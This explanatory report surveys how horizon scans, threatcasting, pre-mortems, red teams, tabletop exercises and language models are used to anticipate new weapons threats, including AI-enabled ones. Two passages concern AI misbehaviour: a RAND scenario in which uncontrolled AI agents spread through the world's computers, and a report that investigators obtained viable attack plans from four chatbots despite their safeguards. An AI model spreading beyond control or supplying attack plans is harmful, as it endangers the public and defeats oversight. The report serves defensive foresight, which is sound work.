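The European Commission's research centre ranked issues in several ways at once in a 2009 scan for the Commission's policy advisers. Reviewers drew most of the issues from 129 published reports (Könnölä, Salo and colleagues, 2012, *Facing the future*). About 270 outside experts then rated 381 issues from 1 to 7 on relevance to EU policy, novelty, and probability of happening by 2025.

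The first analysis used the average ratings. The second used the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings differed, to pick out issues that divided the experts. To find rare events, the third kept the average ratings for relevance and novelty but subtracted the probability rating from eight, so that an issue scored better if the experts thought it less likely.

"A major war by 2020" stood out only in the third analysis. The experts considered it highly improbable but important because its consequences would be severe. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, two years after the item's deadline but close enough to suggest that the item was worth including.

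Keeping an issue on the list didn't guarantee that anyone would act on it. At a two-day workshop, officials and experts combined the issues into broader challenges, and one proposal linked war with water shortages and migration. War was not one of the three overarching challenges they had agreed on by the end, which concerned natural resources, changes in society, and better governance.

### Novel to whom?

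Panelists tend to favour important issues that are already well known, even when the organisers have asked for new ones. Wintle and colleagues have seen this in their own exercises. They recommend a firm chair and a group that accepts the aim of finding new issues. They also suggest asking panelists whether they have heard of each issue, so that the organisers can exclude familiar ones.

Kemp and colleagues asked panellists whether they had heard of each issue and published the answers, but did not set a limit on familiarity. On average, 69 percent of the panel had heard of each issue on the final list, only slightly less than the 71 percent for the shortlist. The 2026 conservation scan set a limit of 55 percent, so a typical issue on Kemp and colleagues' final list would have been too familiar for it. But bioengineers will have heard of many things in their field that are new to everyone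 else, and the 2017 organisers were looking for issues that were relatively unknown outside the field.

Kemp and colleagues also tried using secret devil's advocates. They asked two panelists to suggest more speculative and transformative issues, and two others to argue against the dominant view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final 20. Two of the 38 panelists would normally expect to get about one issue onto the final list. The pair did better partly because they each suggested about twice as many issues as the other panelists. But their suggestions also succeeded more often, with about 44 percent reaching the final list, compared with roughly 22 percent of everyone else's. With only two people, this difference could also be due to who they were, not just what they were asked to do.

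Their suggestions were only a little less familiar than the rest. On average, 68 percent of the panel had heard of each one, or 61 percent if the two best known are left out. It seems hard to surprise a panel of experts even on purpose, at least with ideas they also find plausible.

The bioengineering scans made that trade-off hard to see because they combined novelty, plausibility and impact in one score. A score of 500 could go to a familiar, almost certain issue or to a startling, doubtful one. Kemp and colleagues considered separate scores but decided they would add work for little benefit and make the results harder to compare with the 2017 scan. In the European scan, experts scored each quality separately, and people at the workshop could change the weights and immediately see how the rankings moved. Separate scores would probably be worth the extra work for anyone looking for unlikely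 but very destructive weapons.

The choice of panelists affects the list, though not always in an obvious way. The 2017 bioengineering panel knew more about food, farming and the environment than about medicine, but its final list leaned towards medicine. The organisers thought this might reflect the importance society places on health and the greater investment in health research. The 2020 list was very different. Half the panel was new, but three years had also passed and the organisers had widened their definition of bioengineering, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the change in panelists.

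A scan's definition of its field can be enough to keep an idea off the list. In 2017, "brain–machine interfaces" scored well enough for the final 20, but the panel voted to remove them because they fell outside biological engineering. The 2020 scan used a wider definition, and its list included electronic probes that fuse with living nerve cells.

*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, raises the more basic objection that surveys of hot topics or priority issues do not by themselves count as horizon scanning. It recommends first mapping the political, economic, technological and other forces that drive change, to give people a context in which to look for early signals. Sackman similarly complained that Delphi organisers seldom started from a map of their field.

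### The scan of military AI and human enhancement

Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, applied the procedure to military uses of AI that enhance human performance. They recruited 33 people from eight countries, whose suggestions came to 62 issues after the organisers merged duplicates. Everyone scored the issues privately, and the organisers ranked them by average z-score. At least two cynics researched each issue that went forward. Twenty of the participants met in Boston in June 2022 and agreed on a final list of 12.

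| Scan | Panel | Suggestions | Discussed at workshop | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38 | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Military AI and human enhancement, workshop in 2022 | 33 | 62 | 12 or 20 | 12 |
| Conservation, for 2026 | 26 | 96 | 35 | 15 |

The group expected three of its issues to matter most within five years: AI that helps commanders make decisions, training for people who work with AI, and the effect of brain-controlled artificial limbs on a person's sense of identity. For five to ten years ahead, it chose the use of AI to select recruits, soldiers' consent to enhancement, AI in war games, the protection of civilians, and treatments that alter soldiers' minds before or after deployment. The issues more than ten years away were brain implants that an enemy could hack, the harm of removing enhanced senses when a soldier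 leaves the forces, the monitoring and alteration of brain activity, and direct links between people's brains.

Two of these come close to being new kinds of attack. A single hack of networked implants might harm hundreds or thousands of soldiers at once, and intelligence agencies might use data about how people think to influence an adversary's decisions. Most of the others are ethical questions, which is what the organisers had asked for. Of the 33 participants, 26 came from the humanities and social sciences, so the lack of new weapons on this list is very weak evidence that AI won't make any possible.

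The organisers first approached equal numbers of men and women, but 70 percent of the men they invited accepted, compared with 45 percent of everyone else. The final panel had 24 men and nine women.

They also told participants not to submit topics as broad as artificial general intelligence. This rule follows the bioengineers' advice about broad topics, but it excludes the development that worries Mitre most. The conservation scanners had been less strict and put artificial superintelligence on their list for 2016.

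The workshop participants arrived assuming that AI would only advise and that a human would always stay involved in decisions. Discussion exposed this shared assumption, and some participants relaxed it in cases such as logistics, where removing the human seemed to raise no pressing moral problem.

It is less clear how much the discussion changed the list, because Hereth and colleagues give the number of issues that went to the workshop as 20 in one passage and 12 in another. If it was 12, the private scores had largely determined the list before anyone met, and an idea that only one participant understood would have had little chance of making it.

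The results also took a long time to appear. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the workshop, and the paper came out in December 2025, about three and a half years into the scan's five-year window.

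## How do scenario workshops, red teams and AI systems come up with new threats?

A horizon scan can only sort the threats its panelists suggest, and gives them little help in thinking of new ones. In other exercises, organisers prompt ideas by asking people to tell the story of someone living through an attack, explain a disaster as if it had already happened, or plan as an enemy would. Psychologists have spent more than sixty years testing whether people have more ideas working together or alone, and researchers are now running similar tests on AI systems.

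### Threatcasting

In threatcasting, a group imagines threats about ten years ahead and then works back to the events that would lead to them. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed the method, and his threatcasting lab at Arizona State University has run several workshops with the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. In February 2020 the lab held a two-day workshop for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction. *Digital Weapons of Mass Destabilization*, by Johnson, Brown and Massad, describes the workshop, which explored what such weapons and cyberattacks might do together by 2030.

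About 30 people took part, mostly from universities, national laboratories, government and companies, along with a science fiction writer. They began with recorded talks by outside experts. The computer scientist David Aucsmith explained that old traffic lights had a mechanical bar that prevented two crossing roads from getting a green light at once. Engineers now replace parts like that with general-purpose computers, which are capable of doing what the old parts physically prevented. A historian warned that the massacres following an attack might be worse than the attack.

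The participants combined this material in workbooks and then went through three rounds of storytelling. Each story had to follow a particular person experiencing the threat in a particular place. This rule makes people think past the first explosion or hack, because their character still has to find food, call an ambulance or get out of the city. The workshop produced about 45 stories. The participants also suggested how governments, companies and universities could disrupt each threat, reduce the damage or recover from it. The last step was to identify "flags", events that would suggest a threat was on its way.

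The lab's staff then sorted the stories into three classes of threat:

- Cyberattacks that support a weapon of mass destruction. They might create an opening for it, hamper the rescue, spread panic afterwards, or fake an attack that never happened. In one story, a city's sensors wrongly report a radiological attack and people panic as they flee, although there is no weapon.
- Biological weapons that depend on digital design and cyberattacks.
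- "Digital weapons of mass destabilization", which set off a chain of failures in banking, food or energy until the disruption matches that of a weapon of mass destruction.

The last of these looks most like a new threat category, but Johnson and colleagues themselves cited a precedent. In 2017, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine spread to the shipping company Maersk and caused billions of dollars of damage around the world. The workshop had mostly named a kind of attack that had already happened once. That may still have been useful to the agency, because the usual definitions of a weapon of mass destruction left out purely digital attacks.

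The COVID-19 pandemic, which spread across the United States within weeks of the workshop, provided an unexpected test of its stories. That May, a government commission on cybersecurity published its first lessons from the pandemic, and Johnson and colleagues compared three of them with the stories. Several stories had involved attacks on digital emergency services, and several had involved fraud or blackmail. None had included millions of people starting to work from home, where company networks are harder to protect. The two matches are weak evidence of foresight, because criminals were already doing both things before 2020. Some of the published flags also mention the pandemic and remote working, so the staff must have added to the list after the workshop, and it doesn't show only what the participants foresaw.

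Johnson and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to monitor so many flags. Another problem is that details make stories more convincing when they should make them less so. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though an invasion followed by a breakdown can't be more likely than a breakdown for any reason.

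### Separating the storytellers from the odds

One remedy is to have one group write the stories and another judge how likely they are. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that teams write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and pass them to insurance underwriters, who estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the two groups would then repeat the process.

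Under its terrorism insurance programme, the US government regularly asks insurers what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. One request described a radiological car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, hour and wind direction. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model. If N catastrophes happen in some period and cause losses Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_N, the total loss is their sum. Suppose one kind of attack happens once in 50 years on average and costs 10 billion dollars. It adds 200 million dollars to the expected loss each year, but an analyst who relies only on past events would add nothing for it until it had happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody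 has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Writing stories moves events out of the first group, so underwriters can begin to quantify them.

They favour keeping the writers and underwriters independent. They also expect the process to calm some fears, since a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to give each step a probability.

This proposal has a formal model behind it, but nobody has shown that it works for AI. In the Atlanta request, insurers had to do only the easier part, which was to look up which buildings and workers they covered near that street corner. They didn't have to estimate how likely the bomb was. For a weapon that nobody has built, underwriters would have no such records and would probably have to ask the same experts who wrote the story.

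### Assuming that the worst has happened

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has happened and suggest what caused it. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the exercise for business projects. As Klein (2007) explains in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader describes the plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including ones that would normally be impolitic to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all.

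Klein's examples suggest that some of the benefit is social. One team was preparing software for military air campaign planners. A member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting now pointed out that part of it would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

According to *The premortem*, an online guide to the technique, a 1989 study found that people came up with about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but the study didn't measure whether those reasons were good. Klein overstated this finding when he cited the study, writing that the exercise makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for an event.

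Gallop and Bischoff published a more relevant experiment in 2016, which the guide also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

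This is fairly close to what a search for new weapons requires. But the teams were looking for ways a known plan could go wrong, whereas a future attacker's plan is unknown. The comparison was also with group brainstorming, which other experiments have found to be a poor way of producing ideas. Klein's method has people write alone first, so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from imagining failure.

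In October 2026 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues at Harvard applied the idea to terrorism in a research paper, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They asked how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. The paper drew on safety research and three years of cases in which criminals misused advanced AI, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*. The pre-mortem ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

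Predictions like these need a clear definition of the event. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. He took the thresholds from laws on advanced AI. He hoped the paper would help prevent an attack or, if one happened, make the discussion afterwards better informed so that it didn't happen again.

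Casper told Pazzanese that the harm would probably come through biology, chemistry or computers, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already mainly worry about. Casper also predicted that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a closed model with poor safeguards. The second prediction is hard to get wrong, because if terrorists did get help from a closed model, most people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor.

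A pre-mortem is better at finding new routes to a disaster than new kinds of disaster, because someone has to choose the disaster before the exercise starts. Grids, which organisers use to check for overlooked combinations, have the same limitation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses four classes of crisis and varies three features of each: loss of control, concentration of power, AI with biology, and AI with cyberattacks. For AI with biology, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether they have authority to use the capability, and whether few or many people have access to it. With two settings for each feature, there are eight combinations per class and 32 in all. One is an accident by authorised users of a tool that few people have, which a group thinking about terrorists might easily forget. This partly answers Sackman's complaint that experts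 seldom map a field before listing its threats, but the grid still omits any weapon that fits none of the four classes.

### Asking novelists to be the enemy

In this setting, a red team is a group that thinks like an adversary to invent threats. Some governments have included writers in their red teams. In October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington, Hollywood screenwriters and directors met at a US Army-funded institute in Los Angeles to imagine what terrorists might do next. The Department of Homeland Security later brought thriller writers together with security officials for the same purpose.

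There was some reason to think writers could help. The official commission on the attacks blamed a lack of imagination in government and wanted agencies to make imagining threats part of their routine. It also reported that Richard Clarke, the White House's head of counterterrorism, attributed his awareness of aircraft as possible weapons more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. But Clarke's awareness hadn't led to better defences against suicide hijackers, so having the idea wasn't enough.

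France ran a longer-lasting version, the Red Team Défense, from 2020 to 2023. The defence ministry's innovation agency recruited about ten authors and illustrators, mostly from science fiction, to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. A group of scientists advised them on what was plausible, and a group from the armed forces and the ministry worked out what the scenarios would mean for defence. One story is about a nation of pirates made up partly of people displaced by climate change. In another, people live in digital communities that each show them a different version of reality, which makes it hard for the army to help them in an emergency. The ministry published some of the work and kept the more sensitive parts secret.

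Novelists are used to giving enemies believable motives and have no defence career to protect. They can describe a world in which several things have changed at once, whereas an expert on one technology tends to hold everything else constant. But novelists also want a good plot, and attackers often prefer something cheap and dull that works. The French scientists could remove impossible ideas but couldn't make anyone propose the boring ones. Outsiders can't say how useful the French or American exercises were, because officials have published too little about how they used the ideas.

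Most red teams of this kind consist of specialists. According to Leiden University's *Innovating terrorism with AI* (2024), 26 experts from eleven countries met privately in The Hague that November to think up ways terrorists might exploit AI. They came from universities, industry, law enforcement and government, and the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator co-hosted the meeting.

Red teams can also test a threat that someone else has named. In a RAND study published in 2024, researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and access to the language models of the time made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether those teams would have found other ways to cause mass harm with the models. The study couldn't test this because the organisers had chosen the type of attack.

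### Inventing a threat or rehearsing for one

Many exercises described as exploring future threats rehearse responses to threats the organisers have already chosen. In RAND's Day After AGI series, for example, the organisers write the crisis in advance and the players decide what the government should do about it. Each exercise lasts two hours, has ten to 16 players and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with different people.

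*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, the United States was under a massive cyberattack from an unknown attacker. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers.

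The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also realised the government would have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. The exercise produced useful findings about American preparations, but RAND supplied the threat itself.

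The same goes for a second scenario, Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, then an American company announces that it has built AGI and asks for government support. The players debated the specific risks to the United States if China built AGI first. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This debate comes closer to inventing threats, but its purpose was to choose a response to a crisis that RAND had written.

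Smith and colleagues work this way because they think that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to deal with in advance, and that policy will probably develop through crises. If so, it makes sense to practise for several crises even if none of them happens exactly as written.

| Exercise | What the organisers supply | What the participants supply |
|---|---|---|
| Threatcasting workshop | Expert talks, a subject and a date ten years away | Attackers, victims, attacks and warning signs |
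| Red Team Défense | A period to write about, and advice from scientists | Enemies, weapons and wars |
| Pre-mortem | The disaster | Its causes |
| Day After AGI | The crisis and some possible responses | A decision, and a list of what the government lacks |

A rehearsal can produce new threats if the person playing the enemy is free to improvise. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) complain that officers often train against scripted opponents and may learn to beat the exercise instead of the enemy. Good human opponents need experienced staff and a lot of preparation, so Garinet and Murphy suggest using AI to generate opponents that adapt. They argue for this without testing it, and their purpose is to train officers. Still, an opponent that adapts over thousands of games might occasionally do something no one had planned for.

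### Why people should write before they talk

Most of these exercises put people in a room together at some stage. Experiments have mostly found that people think of fewer ideas in a group than they do separately, although Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, believed that the average person could think of twice as many in a group as alone. In 1958, psychologists at Yale compared groups of four who talked with sets of four people who worked separately and whose ideas were then combined, with duplicates removed. The people working separately produced nearly twice as many ideas.

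By 1987, researchers had compared brainstorming in groups with working separately 22 times. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed these comparisons and found that people working separately did better in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. Diehl and Stroebe then tried to find out why. People in a group might let others do the work, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time.

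In the most revealing experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone. Some could speak whenever they liked. Others had to wait while lights showed that another member of their group was talking. Those who had to wait produced about half as many ideas or fewer, even when they couldn't hear the others. Laziness and embarrassment had smaller effects in the other experiments. People who are waiting seem either to forget their idea or to spend the time trying to remember it instead of thinking of another.

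Later work supports this. In 1991, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the results of 20 studies and found that larger groups lost more. The loss shrinks or disappears when people type their ideas at the same time and read each other's on a screen. Large groups that work this way can outperform the same number of people working alone. Members of talking groups tend to believe they did better together, perhaps because they remember other people's ideas as partly their own.

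Discussion may still be useful in a weapons workshop. Most of these experiments used students and simple questions that everyone was equally able to answer, and they mainly counted ideas. A new weapon might depend on one fact known to a biologist and another known to a programmer, who may never put them together if they work in separate rooms. Few of the experiments tested problems that require people to combine different knowledge.

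Producing more ideas doesn't guarantee a better choice. In 2006 Eric Rietzschel and colleagues had people generate ideas alone or in groups and then pick the best ones. People working alone had more ideas, and more original ones, but their final choices were no better than those of the groups. In 2010 Karan Girotra and colleagues had people work alone for the first ten minutes of a half-hour session and then together. These groups had more ideas, and better ones, than groups that talked throughout, and were better at recognising which ideas were good.

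A sensible workshop would therefore start with silent writing, then let people read everyone's ideas, and only then hold a discussion to combine the ideas and explain how they might work. Horizon scans and pre-mortems already begin with silent writing. A threatcasting workshop could easily do the same by having each participant sketch a victim and an attack before anyone speaks.

### Can a language model have the ideas?

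A language model doesn't have to take turns, as people in a workshop do, and it can produce thousands of suggestions in an afternoon. It is harder to judge whether the suggestions are good and how many of them are really different.

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests, comparing research ideas from a language model with ideas from people. They recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Forty-nine each wrote a proposal, the model wrote others on the same topics, and reviewers scored them without knowing which were the model's. The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.8 for the human ones, but thought the model's ideas might be slightly less practical.

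In 2025 Si and colleagues followed this up by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the model and from people, with each researcher spending more than 100 hours. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the scores for the model's ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas and its lead disappeared, which showed that some of its ideas had sounded better than they were. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to think of weapons, because nobody should build the weapons to find out which ideas work. The test is only practical for threats that people can check safely, such as flaws in software on an isolated computer.

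The model also repeated itself. When Si and colleagues had it write 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. By contrast, merging duplicates shortened the 2026 conservation scan's list by only two. Still, 200 ideas are more than twice as many as the 88 on that list, and the model produced them without months of correspondence. How well they cover the field depends on whether they are spread across it or concentrated in one part.

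Two studies from 2025 suggest that crowding is common. Lennart Meincke and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. In most comparisons, the ideas of people who used it were more alike. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently gave theirs the same name. Using the model may well give one person a better idea, but a panel whose members all consult it could end up with a narrower list.

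Using several companies' models doesn't solve this. Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models often gave very similar answers. When they asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

In a simulated panel, an organiser has one model play 20 or 30 different experts. The idea has some support from forecasting. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions about coming events, and found them about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people. But a median works partly because members make different mistakes, which cancel out. When Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in 2025, they found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer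 about 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Thirty characters played by one model are likely to be even more alike, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that they are right.

Companies have since replaced the models in all these experiments with far more capable ones, so the results on quality are probably out of date. Today's models may well have better ideas than the ones Si and colleagues tested, but it is less clear that their ideas are more varied. One suspected cause of sameness is training that rewards a model for the answers people like best, and more of that training could make the ideas more alike. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle the matter for weapons. Researchers would need a list of good ideas to compare with, and would have strong reasons not to publish it. Commercial models' safeguards wouldn't reliably stop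 such an exercise, or a real attacker. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that US government investigators got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots in 2026.

For now, the evidence favours bringing in the model after people have written their own lists, because they may all start from the same few ideas if they see its suggestions first. An organiser can then give it the combined list and ask for what is missing, or have it fill in every square of a grid, including the dull ones that a tired panel would skip. It could also do the job of the "cynic", who researches each suggestion before a horizon scanning workshop.

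Language models may be most useful for reading existing research. Most automated scans rely on keyword tools, but a language model can search by meaning, so it might connect papers from two unrelated fields that describe parts of the same capability. It can't read secret research, though, unless somebody gives it access.

For its report on technology trends from 2023 to 2043, NATO's science organisation drew partly on software that analysed large numbers of research papers to show which fields were growing. NATO's strategic initiative on horizon scanning relied on people to study AI. Guarguaglini's *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* describes an opening workshop in The Hague where more than 80 experts from research institutes, industry and universities discussed the military implications of AI. They saw demonstrations of AI trained on NATO's data but did not use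 AI to do the scanning.

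## Who looks for new weapons inside governments and treaty bodies?

Most of the exercises described so far are one-time events. Some governments and international bodies also have staff, or a panel of scientists, whose regular work includes looking for technology that could lead to new weapons. A standing unit can return to a subject every few years to see what has changed, and it usually knows which official will receive its reports. It also answers to superiors and has a budget to protect, which may make it more cautious than a group of novelists.

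A study funded by Germany's foreign ministry shows the drawback of a one-off project. For *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked 30 experts how mature 12 military technologies would be by 2040, then asked them 54 questions about the likely effects of each one. Four of the 12 were uses of AI. The experts answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the report came out that September, when several of the technologies were already being tested in the war. The project's grant ended the same year, whereas a standing unit could have asked the same experts again.

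### NATO's twenty-year view

NATO's main public attempt to look ahead is *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, which its Science and Technology Organization published in April 2025. The organization coordinates joint research by member countries, so it can draw on thousands of scientists.

Its staff reviewed the organization's own research projects, recent publications and "Technology Watch Cards", short notes on technologies that might matter to the alliance. They surveyed the network of scientists several times. With some help from AI tools, they also looked for common themes in national strategies, foresight studies and think-tank reports. Participants in two 2024 workshops, one called "Young Voices", helped analyse the trends. The report rates how strongly each trend might affect NATO, from 0 to 10, and estimates when it might reach full maturity.

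The result was six "macro trends": new areas of competition between states, the race for AI and quantum technology, the biotechnology revolution, unequal access to resources, declining public trust, and growing dependence on technology. None of these is a weapon, and they are about as broad as "regulation of bioengineering", the kind of topic the bioengineering scanners had tried to keep off their list.

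Readers have to search the chapters for material on weapons. The chapter on AI and quantum technology is mostly about how countries, chiefly the United States and China, compete for investment, talent and research, and it covers military uses of AI only briefly. It warns that companies will sell the most advanced tools to the public, so terrorists, criminals and unusually powerful individuals will have them too. Its only sentence on artificial general intelligence predicts "even more revolutionary" effects on research if anyone develops it.

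The biotechnology chapter predicts that advances in synthetic biology will make chemical and biological weapons more accessible. AI tools trained on biological data, combined with gene editing, could help someone create diseases that resist existing treatments, and some future weapons might target particular people or groups. The report says such weapons could become as harmful as nuclear ones in the long term. Elsewhere it mentions anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons, and quantum sensors that might detect submarines.

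Most of these ideas were familiar by 2025, and two of them, directed-energy weapons and lethal biological agents, were on RAND's list in 1964. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* faults the NATO report for neglecting disruptive change and being unclear about its method. Both criticisms seem fair. The note on method doesn't give the number of scientists surveyed or explain how the staff arrived at six trends. The report probably neglects disruptive change because it relies on current research projects and published strategies, which mainly cover what institutions are already working on.

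Outsiders can't judge the whole exercise, though, because a second, classified volume recommends technology for future warfare. Any specific ideas for weapons are more likely to be there.

NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that plans how the alliance's forces should develop, runs separate foresight work that drew on more than 800 participants in 2023. NATO also keeps a list of emerging and disruptive technologies. According to *Science and technology trends*, a report from the British government conference centre Wilton Park, the alliance has removed data from this list because it now counts as mature, and has added new materials, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications. Removing items is useful because a list that only grows eventually stops helping readers choose between them.

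### A reader at the top of the Pentagon

The Office of Net Assessment has a much smaller audience. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the office began in 1973 to give the defense secretary independent comparisons of American and Soviet military strength, including where each side was heading. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until 2015. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of around $20 million, and it commissioned many of its studies from outside scholars and companies.

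One of the best-known signals that Marshall's office picked up came from Soviet officers, who wrote in the early 1980s that accurate missiles linked to sensors and computers would transform war. The office took the idea seriously, and an assessment it produced in 1992 influenced American defence debates for the next decade. RAND's 1964 panel had missed a similar idea, but Marshall's office could read about it in what the Soviet military had already published.

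Reporting to one powerful person helps an office only while that person wants its reports. On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts canceled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the same day that the department would rebuild the office to fit the department's priorities, according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The office later reopened, and in March 2026 the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment* described the closure as temporary and the restored office as having a smaller budget.

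The office had critics long before Hegseth. Senator Chuck Grassley had complained for years that it paid contractors for work that had little to do with net assessment. Most of its output is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which commissioned the 2020 threatcasting workshop, pays for research on detectors, vaccines and protective equipment as well as for studies of future threats. If workshop participants suggest a worrying use of biology, the agency can fund a scientist to find out whether current detectors would pick it up, whereas the Office of Net Assessment could only commission another study.

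Britain divides the work similarly. The defence ministry's think tank publishes a broad survey of global trends, and the 2024 edition looks ahead to 2055. The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which contributed to the NATO report, has chemical and biological laboratories at Porton Down where its scientists can test ideas.

### Chemical weapons have a science board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a permanent source of scientific advice because the treaty requires one. Its Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The board can propose temporary groups on particular subjects, and it recommended one on AI that began work in January 2025 (OPCW,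 2025).

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the work of the group, whose 15 members came from 14 countries and were drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. They met twice in The Hague, once in Shanghai, and online every two weeks for much of the year. They heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts and three from OPCW staff, who explained what inspectors needed and what limited their work. The members then split into four subgroups and produced 16 recommendations.

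This work was issue-centred, in that the group concentrated on developments directly relevant to the OPCW and set aside "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". It found that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It also thought that automated laboratories, which people can increasingly control remotely, might reduce the need for tacit knowledge. If so, inspectors could no longer rely on some of the usual signs of a weapons programme, such as the recruitment of experienced chemists.

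Two recommendations come closest to a search for new threats. One is to list signs of AI misuse for national authorities to look for. The other is to explore using AI to find dangerous chemicals, and ways of making them, that existing controls might miss. A new agent would still be illegal, because the treaty covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. But inspectors may find it harder to detect a substance they have not been told to expect.

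The biological weapons treaty has no equivalent board. Member states have discussed many proposals for a scientific review process without reaching a consensus, so the work depends on countries' own initiative (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, 2022). In February 2024, scientific academies held a trial run in Trieste with 38 experts from 32 countries, using AI as the test subject (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). By August 2026, diplomats and scientists were discussing a permanent body made up of a large group open to all member states and a smaller committee that would write reports. The working group on strengthening the treaty finishes this month, and Pugwash expects member states to consider its recommendations at a conference in 2027 (*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, 2026).

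### A conference that makes chemists think about weapons

Since 2014, Switzerland has partly filled this gap with a conference series called Spiez Convergence. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs it with the Center for Security Studies at the university ETH Zurich. The name refers to the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. For example, chemists now make genetic material for biologists, and manufacturers use enzymes to produce chemicals.

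The organisers choose subjects and speakers according to whether the research might affect the chemical or biological weapons treaty. Speakers come from universities and from companies of all sizes, and arms control officials in the audience join the discussion. Some subjects, such as DNA manufacture, come up repeatedly. Brackmann and colleagues, who include some of the organisers, report that others have turned out to matter so little to the treaties that the conference can stop following them.

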